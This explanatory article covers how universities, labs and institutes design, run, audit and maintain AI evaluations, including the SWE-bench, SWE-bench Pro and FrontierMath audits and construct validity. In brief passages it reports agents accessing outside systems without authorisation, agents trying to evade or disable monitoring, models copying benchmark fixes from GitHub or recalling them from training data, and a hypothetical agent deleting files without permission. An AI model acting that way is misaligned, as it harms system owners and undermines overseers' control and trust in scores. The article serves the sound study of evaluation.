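# How universities and research laboratories develop AI tests, stay independent, and review each other's evaluations

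## What an AI test is, who runs it, and what would justify trusting it

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing, together with an interpretation of the result. Most evaluations today concern large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text and computer code, and AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The companies that build and release these models (developers) publish test results when they release a product, and customers, investors and regulators rely on those results because they have little other evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capability as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the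 buyer cannot judge directly. Regulators can hardly judge it better, since they too see only scores, incident reports and press coverage.

A score is therefore only as trustworthy as the reasons for believing it, and the people who produce scores have not yet agreed on what those reasons should be. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft testing guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, says that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

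Demand for outside testing rose that year, after developers' agents accessed real systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the wave of similar admissions that followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Anthropic and OpenAI then expanded their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and in September several developers called for such evaluators to work inside the companies.

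### From a question to a published score

Suppose a research group wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for such work, *Best Practice* (2026). The guide's first step is to decide what the answer will be used for, because a test for ranking models may differ from a test for judging a risk. The group then defines what it intends to measure, precisely enough to make clear what is excluded. For instance, skill at written science questions does not include skill at laboratory work.

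The group next chooses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. GPQA-Diamond, a collection of difficult multiple-choice science questions, would suit the purpose. NIST used results from 22 models on this and two other common benchmarks in a study of measurement uncertainty. Before relying on GPQA-Diamond, the group reads some of the questions, checks that they are neither so easy nor so hard that every model scores alike, and considers whether the model's training data included them. If it did, the model may score higher than it would on new questions.

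Testing a model requires a harness, the software around it during the test. The harness includes the wording of the prompts, any tools and memory, the time limits and the code that marks the answers. Packages such as Inspect and Moonshot supply much of this ready-made, but the group running the test still has many choices to make, and these affect the score. A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. The group therefore tries out prompts and settings on some of the questions and calculates the final score from others it has not looked at. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for first exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. It ranks failing to keep these sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

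The group then runs the test, first on a small batch to catch bugs. It asks each question several times because a model can give different answers to the same question. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For open-ended answers, testers often use a second language model with a written grading scheme, and compare a sample of its marks with human ones. They keep a full record of inputs and outputs, along with the model version and every setting.

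If the final portion holds 50 questions and the model gets 38 right, the score is 76%. Treating those questions as a random sample of all the similar questions one might have asked, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 64% to 88%. A rival model with 80% on the same questions has not shown itself to be better. Somebody has to say so in words, and that interpretation is part of the evaluation. (Usage varies on this point. The Network applies the word "evaluation" to the set of tasks alone, while noting that others call a single such set a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity. The wider sense is more useful, since a sound number can still carry an unsound conclusion.)

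The score may appear in a research paper or on a public ranking. Developers usually publish scores in a system card, which reports a released model's tests and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares system cards with a company's financial statements. Both have the weakness that the party with the most at stake prepares them. NPR found that system cards often give little detail on how developers arrived at their results.

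Question-and-answer tests are the simplest kind. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several others. The institute gives AI agents a computer system to break into and checks whether they find a hidden "flag". It has specialists probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, which is called red teaming. It also compares people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests are fast and cover a lot of ground, but the institute warns against basing strong claims on them alone.

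### Evaluation, verification and audit

The group in the example set out to discover something. Brundage and colleagues use the term "verification" for a different job, checking a claim that somebody has already made. Their example is a developer's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Confirming that figure may require records and interviews but no test of the model.

An audit can involve both activities, and it compares the results with stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) categorises audit differently, placing it under verification alongside certification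 and conformity assessment. It also excludes legal duties to audit that don't specify what the audit must examine, which seems right, because an audit without criteria can't be passed or failed. An Illinois law, SB 315, does specify criteria. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's own requirements.

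People who treat a good evaluation score as a certificate confuse evaluation with certification. The AI Security Institute said in its early account that the science was too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Even a formal verification has a limited scope. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a finding should apply to a defined service, not to a model or brand in general. The same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and perhaps only the screening warrants an independent check.

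### Who writes and runs the tests

Writing a test and running it can be separated, though less easily than it seems. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary can blur, and that interpreting a result correctly may require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Five kinds of organization do this work.

University groups have no model to sell, and they can spend years on questions that no customer would pay to have answered. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University produced HELM, a framework that tests many models under standardised conditions and measures several qualities besides accuracy. Thurnherr and colleagues say that independent, grant-funded work of this kind leaves room for experiment and replication but has weaker quality control. Academics mostly test publicly available systems,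 so their methods spread easily, but they learn little about unreleased models or a developer's internal safeguards.

Non-profit evaluators get more access to developers' models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and has worked with models that developers had not released. It has both specialist staff and working relationships with several developers, a combination that university departments rarely have. Those relationships are also the weak point, because today's outside evaluators depend on company goodwill, according to Brundage and colleagues. The field is also small. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

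Developers have the training data, the unreleased versions, the engineers, and the chance to test during training and fix what they find, all of which everyone else has to ask for. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents in which agents tried to evade or disable them. An outsider would not have had those recordings. But *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity, a limit that remains however sophisticated the testing is. Brundage and colleagues add that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a launch date.

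Only the developer can retrain a closed model or restrict its use, so outside evaluators depend on developers to act on their findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. This count would miss any developer that acted without saying so or without crediting the finding.

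Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute can use classified information, which matters when testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and they answer to the public rather than to a client. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British institute, together with its American counterpart, has found safety problems that developers corrected before release. Thurnherr and colleagues see drawbacks in this arrangement because it is expensive and does little to encourage other test-builders.

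Industry consortia have a more limited role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led association, has issued an initial statement of best practices, which gives guidance on testing rather than scores. Its advantage is that rival developers belong to it, so several companies can adopt a procedure at once if they agree on it there. However, those companies are agreeing on how their own products will be tested.

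"Third-party evaluator" usually means anyone outside the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes between first-party testing, which is done in-house, second-party testing, which is done under contract, and third-party testing, which is independent. By these definitions, some of what companies announce as third-party evaluation is second-party. Testing under contract can still produce sound results, but readers have reason to ask what the contract permits.

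### What would justify trust

Trust in a result should depend first on whether the test measures what its developers claim, a property researchers call construct validity. A high score on written chemistry questions is evidence that a model can answer such questions, but claiming that it can help a novice in a laboratory requires further evidence. The Network notes that automated marking weakens construct validity by encouraging testers to choose whatever a machine can score easily.

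Other people should also be able to get the same result. A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again when it repeats the test, and reproducible if different laboratories get it, which is harder to achieve and more persuasive. Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in implementation, model version, or even the timing of requests can change results substantially, and published reports often omit such details.

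Trust in a test also depends on the tester's freedom to report bad news. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, for developers not to own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and for no payment to depend on the findings. The letter is about evaluators working inside companies, but its conditions make sense for any evaluator.

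Finally, qualified people who took no part in the work should have examined its design, evidence and conclusions. This peer review can begin before there are any results. The AI Security Institute writes its methods and draft reports before it receives a model, partly to leave time for criticism from its research directors and external advisers.

A result can have three of these properties and still mislead because it lacks the fourth. Suppose a developer hires an evaluation group to find out how often its coding agent deletes files without permission. The group runs 400 tasks each on an office laptop, a web server and a hospital records system, and writes a separate report on each system. The agent deletes files without permission in 4 of the laptop tasks, 36 of the server tasks and 56 of the hospital tasks. Under the contract, the group needs the developer's consent to publish, and the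 developer approves only the laptop report.

That report makes claims only about laptops, and its tasks test those claims fairly. A second laboratory runs the same tasks and counts 5 improper deletions where the group counted 4. Three outside specialists read the code and the records and find no error. A reader concludes that the agent fails 1% of the time, but the group's own files show 96 failures in 1,200 tasks, or 8%. The fault lies in a contract that the report's readers have never seen. The specialists could not have caught the problem because nobody sent them the other two reports, and repeating the laptop tasks would not have revealed it either.

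## How research groups build tests that others adopt

SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks that a group led from Princeton University published in October 2023. Ten months later OpenAI released a checked version, and developers began quoting scores on it when they released models. In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop quoting them. What went right and wrong in between is unusually well documented because the tasks, the answers and the marking code are all public.

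### Choosing an ability and collecting tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to measure real software engineering. Existing coding tests mostly required a few self-contained lines, whereas a working programmer has to find the right place to make a change in a large program that other people wrote. The researchers also needed an ability that could be marked automatically. Coding suits this because programmers already check their work with tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do.

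The group took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, rather than writing them itself. Someone who finds a bug in a project there files a report, called an issue. Someone else may then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, which the people in charge of the project merge if they approve. The group collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and used a computer to select those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept as tasks only the 2,294 cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass.

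For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The codebases average 438,000 lines. The model must produce a patch, or set of edits, which the harness applies before running the tests. A task counts as resolved if the patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, resolved 1.96%.

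This provided realistic tasks with little effort, since volunteers had already supplied the problem, a correct answer and tests for checking answers. But they had written those tests to check one particular fix, for colleagues who had followed the discussion, so the tests might not fairly judge an outsider's solution.

### Confirming the answers and setting a human baseline

The automated filters established that one correct solution passed each task's tests. Somebody has to read the tasks to check whether other correct solutions would pass too, and whether the issue tells a newcomer enough to write one.

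OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with SWE-bench's authors to produce a checked version of the benchmark. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full set. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI discarded a task if any one of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of those that remained.

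The developers were looking for examples like one in the original set, in which the issue described software that ignored one of its own settings. The test required any solution to display a warning with the exact wording that the project's members had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the checked one. To see whether it had merely made the test easier, OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty. Scores also rose within the groups, as one would expect if the checkers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

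SWE-bench has never had a human baseline, which is the score that people achieve on the same tasks under the same conditions. OpenAI's developers only estimated how long each fix would take, putting 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes and 45 at over an hour. These estimates are for an engineer who can work out the solution, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. A score of 80% therefore doesn't establish whether a model is better or worse than a professional programmer.

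### Scoring code and release

Other people will adopt a benchmark only if they can run it. OpenAI and the SWE-bench authors built a new harness that runs each task in a container, a sealed package holding the exact software the task needs, so that a correct patch would not fail because of how the tester's computer was set up. Even so, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

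Cost also affects whether others adopt a test. The SWE-bench researchers had already released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks for people who could not afford to run all 2,294. They also publish leaderboards that rank the results. Low starting scores probably helped too, because they left developers room to report progress for years.

### The audits of 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were to blame, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common fault was tests that accepted only one way of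 writing the solution. Other tests checked for things the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests covered all three bugs fixed in the original pull request, but the task description covered only one.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a model had trouble solving them. The engineers found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, which is a minimum because they did not review the other 362. Choosing problems this way also made it hard to catch tests that accept wrong answers, because a model would tend to pass those tasks and they would be left out of the sample.

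If the 82 faulty problems could not be solved without inside information, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above what the best models had already reached. Some models did have inside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

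OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. This is good evidence that each model's training data included some of the problems, but it does not show how many points that added to their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) had presented 1,865 problems from 41 projects, all described as human-verified. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, moved its public dashboard to the new test (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). On the 731 public problems, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

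OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how the company reached its decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspect, and OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated the problems and a researcher made the final judgement, which was that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each problem and judged 249 to be broken. The two counts are 27% and 34% of the public problems, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

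The figure to compare with SWE-bench Pro's 30% is the 16% minimum for SWE-bench Verified, not February's 59.4%, so the audits don't show that SWE-bench Pro was the sounder test. Neither audit had people examine the problems left out of its selection, so both benchmarks could be worse than they look.

SWE-bench Pro had faulty problems, and some models also copied answers from the projects' own records of past changes. The ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because of this copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had taken the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those 351.

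Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, published their repaired benchmark in October 2026. They corrected 391 of the 731 problems and discarded 89, together 66% of the total, though not all of these problems had been giving wrong results. In 223 of them, the team changed only the marking files, for instance so that the harness ran just the relevant tests.

When a test checked for behaviour that the instructions left out, the engineers repairing the tasks could add it to the instructions but could not loosen the test. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a computer, and the test expected the name "Sample". The original instructions did not say to drop the ".app" ending, so some agents answered "Sample.app". The engineers added a sentence telling agents to drop it. To check such a correction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its answer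 had to solve the task from the new instructions alone.

On the repaired set, the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2% of the problems and the strongest 99.4%. Dan and colleagues argue that the set is still useful for comparing cheaper models and catching faults in new products. That seems fair, but the full set was already too easy for ranking the best models when it came out.

### FrontierMath

Specialists make mistakes even when they write every problem from scratch instead of borrowing tasks. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, with funding from OpenAI, as a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model must submit its answer as a short computer program so that a machine can mark it.

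In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records the results, which Epoch released on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. Of the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. Scores rose after the correction, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, as backlist reported in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

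Very hard problems are difficult to check because few people can solve them. Researchers may notice an error only when a strong solver repeatedly gets an answer that differs from the official one. *Life after benchmark saturation* (Nadgir and colleagues, 2026), cited by Dan and colleagues, argues that many flaws stay hidden until AI agents are good enough to run into them. If so, careful checking before release can't find every flaw.

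Epoch keeps all but 12 of the problems private. Models are therefore less likely to meet them in training, but the thousands of people who might spot a wrong answer never see the question. SWE-bench made its problems public, so other people pointed out its errors for free, but its answers ended up in training data.

### Retirement

A benchmark's developers cannot make other people stop using it, even if they stop supporting it themselves. Epoch now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Yet in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI's audit, *TestJack*, a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, still called it the de facto standard for testing programming agents. The SWE-bench site still displays its leaderboards. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, the Verified leaderboard has accepted entries only from academic and research teams since November 2025.

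Discussions of retiring a test mostly concern saturation, when the top models score so alike that the test no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports on a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated. Age made less difference than one might expect, since 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two.

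Repairs can also leave several versions in circulation. SWE-bench Pro now exists in its original form with 731 public problems and in Scale AI's version with 642. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), from another group, rewrites 102 of the problems. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, uses its own selection of 618. Anyone who quotes a SWE-bench Pro score has to say which version they mean.

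### Shared infrastructure

Some groups have had more influence through the tools they built for running tests than through any test of their own. An early example is Stanford's HELM, from 2022. Developers at the time chose their own benchmarks and test conditions, and HELM was meant to replace these with standardised tests. By 2025 it had grown into a family of leaderboards, including ones for safety and medicine. HELM was designed for models that answer a prompt, but much current testing involves agents that work on their own with a computer. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose tests include *SWE-bench Verified*, does a similar job for agents.

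In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software package for writing and running evaluations. Each test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. Because these parts are separate, a tester can change the model or the prompts without changing the scorer. METR published its own format for agent tasks the same year. Each task is a small program that prepares the computer, gives the agent its instructions and scores what it did, so another laboratory can run METR's tasks without METR's other software. METR later moved its own testing to Inspect, which meant it no longer had to maintain a separate system.

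A newer format, Harbor, packages each task with its container, a known correct solution, the tests, and the limits on time and memory. Anyone can then rebuild a task and run the known solution to see whether it still passes, and this check can run automatically whenever someone proposes a change.

Moving old tests into a shared format can introduce new mistakes. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined 34 tasks from a collection that drew on 29 benchmarks, many of which the collection's builders had rewritten for Harbor. Their AI-assisted check flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 were defective. The reviewers also found two bugs in shared marking code that together affected 13 tasks. Because the code is shared, repairing a bug once fixes it for every task that uses the code.

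### Who maintains a test after publication

The same researchers, at Stanford and Cornell, studied what happens to a benchmark that nobody maintains. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer. Before release, its builders searched for ways to cheat and had people and language models review the tasks. Within months, it had more than 50 open fault reports from users. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 tasks. In 12 of those, a software package, website or other outside resource that the task relied on had changed since the benchmark's release. The researchers call the backlog "benchmark maintenance debt".

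After the repairs, some agents' scores moved by as much as 12 percentage points, but none of the 19 agents moved by more than three places in the ranking. An unrepaired benchmark may therefore still rank agents roughly correctly, while giving inaccurate scores and putting close rivals in the wrong order.

A common explanation for neglect is that academic careers reward creating new benchmarks, which brings papers, recognition and citations, but not answering bug reports. The students who wrote the code also eventually graduate. The SWE-bench team's news list fits this explanation. Since SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, the team has announced new benchmarks and tools such as CodeClash and ProgramBench. OpenAI paid for both of the large reviews described above, in which people checked the original tasks.

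Some research groups do work on the upkeep of existing tests. The SWE-bench team numbers the versions of its standard testing setup and, according to its documentation, makes only general fixes to avoid tuning the setup to produce higher scores. Buchanan and colleagues, who are university researchers, turned a benchmark repair into a paper, and Nadgir and colleagues wrote theirs about what to do with a benchmark once models have mastered it. Academics can evidently get credit for upkeep when it takes the form of a large audit with striking numbers and a new version to name. It is much less clear who gets credit for keeping a website link working. These examples also come from famous benchmarks, which plenty of people had reason to repair, so they are weak evidence about the many tests that few people use.

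Money may be as much of an obstacle as credit. The 23 engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. Few research grants set aside professional programmers' wages for a benchmark released the year before. AI agents can reduce the cost, but they can't yet do the work alone. When Buchanan and colleagues compared their automated check of Terminal-Bench with the final list of repairs, only 57% of the tasks it had flagged were on the list, and it had missed 29% of the tasks on the list. Because the check had helped to produce that list, these figures may overstate its accuracy. Their system can propose a repair, but a human maintainer has to approve it.

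### What universities and developers each do better

University groups have been good at finding something worth measuring and showing everyone how they measure it. Jimenez and colleagues saw that old bug reports could test a model's programming ability, at a time when the best model could solve almost none of them. They had no product whose score they needed to protect. Because they published everything, a company with more money could check their work and publicly report its flaws.

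Developers can afford that checking. They can also run a strong model on the same problem 64 times, read its private reasoning and search their own training data, none of which an outsider can normally do. But a developer has more reason to look for tests that reject correct solutions, which lower its scores, than for tests that accept bad ones, which raise them. OpenAI's February audit looked where the first kind of error would be. Its July audit looked for both kinds, and the engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions through as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

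Developers can also spread a test before anyone has examined it properly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after checking for signs that models had seen the answers in training and finding fewer than before. It audited the tasks only afterwards, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months after making it.

A university group and a developer produced SWE-bench Verified together, with the group supplying the original benchmark and the developer supplying the money. It was a clear improvement, though faults remained. In July OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers would write specifically for testing models. That should avoid the problems that come with borrowed bug reports, but mathematicians also wrote FrontierMath's problems specifically for testing models, so whoever pays for such a benchmark should set aside money to audit it again once models start doing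 well.

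## Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath checked for wrong answers and unfair marking. A benchmark without either flaw can still mislead if people take its score as evidence of an ability that its tasks barely require. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and the term construct validity comes from their work in the 1950s. Nobody can directly observe a trait such as openness to experience, so psychologists infer it from questionnaire answers. An AI model's reasoning ability or safety is just as hard to observe directly.

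### Five kinds of evidence

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems. Solving a problem of this kind might involve calculating how much a bakery takes in a week if it sells 12 loaves a day at £3 each and closes on Sundays. A program compares the model's final number with the stored answer, which here would be 216. People cite GSM8K scores as evidence of mathematical reasoning, and several kinds of evidence are relevant to whether they should.

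A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability it claims to measure. GSM8K has good content validity as a test of everyday arithmetic, but poor content validity as a test of mathematics in general, because it has no proofs or calculus.

If GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other mathematics tests, such as competition problems. This agreement is called convergent validity. It proves little on its own, because the scores would also agree if some models were better at everything. Researchers therefore also look for discriminant validity, which here means that GSM8K scores should follow competition mathematics scores more closely than they follow scores on a history quiz. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford,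 explains that if mathematics tests agree with each other no better than they agree with history trivia, there is no evidence that models have a distinct mathematical ability.

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts later performance. A school that picks a tutoring program for its high GSM8K score assumes that the program will give pupils more correct explanations. To check this, someone would have to have pupils use several models and see whether the ones with higher scores gave more correct explanations.

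Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use. Pupils asking an AI tutor for help with maths may leave out parts of the question, show muddled working and ask follow-up questions, whereas GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gives the complete question and scores only the final number. An artificial test can still predict classroom performance well, and realism doesn't guarantee good prediction, so resemblance and predictive accuracy need separate evidence.

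### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark builders gather such evidence. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189. A small language model then removed papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. In a check of 50 papers, the model had wrongly removed one of the nine that belonged in the review.

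The experts answered a fixed list of questions, called a codebook, about each paper. They recorded whether the paper defined the ability being tested (the "phenomenon") and whether people agree on that definition. They also recorded where the tasks came from, how the authors chose them, and whether anyone would really use a model for such tasks. Other questions covered the marking, the statistics, and any comparison with similar benchmarks, people or more realistic settings. The last questions covered whether the authors had defended the validity of their own test.

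Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but roughly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Reviewers found 18 cases where authors claimed more than their own definition allowed and 435 where claim and definition matched. Problems arose more often in turning the definition into tasks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% took at least some material from earlier benchmarks.

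Bean and colleagues report that 27% used convenience samples, which are tasks chosen because they were easy to get. (In their results section, they describe the 27% as additional to 12.3% that used only convenience samples, which would make the total about 39%.) Such tasks may have been selected for some other purpose. AIME, for instance, is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on AIME problems therefore does not show how well it handles awkward numbers.

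Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity. The figure for comparison with realistic settings, 31.2%, overstates how common such comparisons are, because it includes 119 benchmarks that reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers made a comparison. Evidence that a score predicts anything outside the test is therefore very rare.

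These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including some of the most quoted ones.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
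|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Names the ability and the task, but does not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Slips in arithmetic can cost marks; its authors gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results; reworded versions of the problems would help |
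| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, because the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Has no hidden set of problems, and models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | Reports several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Its authors did not, though other researchers later did |
| Justify construct validity | Explains how it differs from earlier mathematics sets, but not how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

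They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The same scores can be good evidence for a narrow claim but not for a broad one, so validity has to be judged for each claim about a test rather than for the test alone.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Few benchmark builders check convergent and discriminant validity, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on all of them and grouped the benchmarks by what their builders said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They set aside eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar or the answer format had distorted the results. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely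 the two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed.

Tests of the same capability agreed with one another, but reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Summarisation was the only capability in the study that the tests distinguished from the others. The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Desai and colleagues caution that this need not mean the tests are badly made. "Bias" may cover several different tendencies, and a model can have one without the others.

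BBQ, a popular bias test, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. For example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons carelessly about the passage. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new model.

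Benchmarks that use a language model to mark free-form answers also tended to rank models similarly, whatever subject they tested. Desai and colleagues used shared marking format and shared subject together to predict how well two benchmarks would agree, and shared format had about twice the effect of shared subject.

One pair of concepts, refusal and over-refusal, clearly passed the check of whether their tests measure what they claim to. Researchers built over-refusal tests to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that refusal tests can't detect. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, as one would expect if the two groups of tests measured different faults.

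The finding about reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. If better models tend to be better at everything, two distinct abilities could still rise together from model to model. Simple correlations therefore cannot show whether two tests measure the same ability or different ones.

### Latent factor models

Psychologists deal with this by estimating the hidden abilities behind a whole table of scores. The basic latent factor model is

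x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores on all the tests, and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, or factors. L is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each ability is linked to each test. The last term, e, covers whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions. Researchers observe only x and estimate the rest from how scores rise and fall together across many models. If mathematical ability is real and distinct, GSM8K and competition problems should both have high loadings on one factor, and a history quiz should have a lower loading on it.

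*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to the scores of 156 language models on 10 common benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The researchers took this as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

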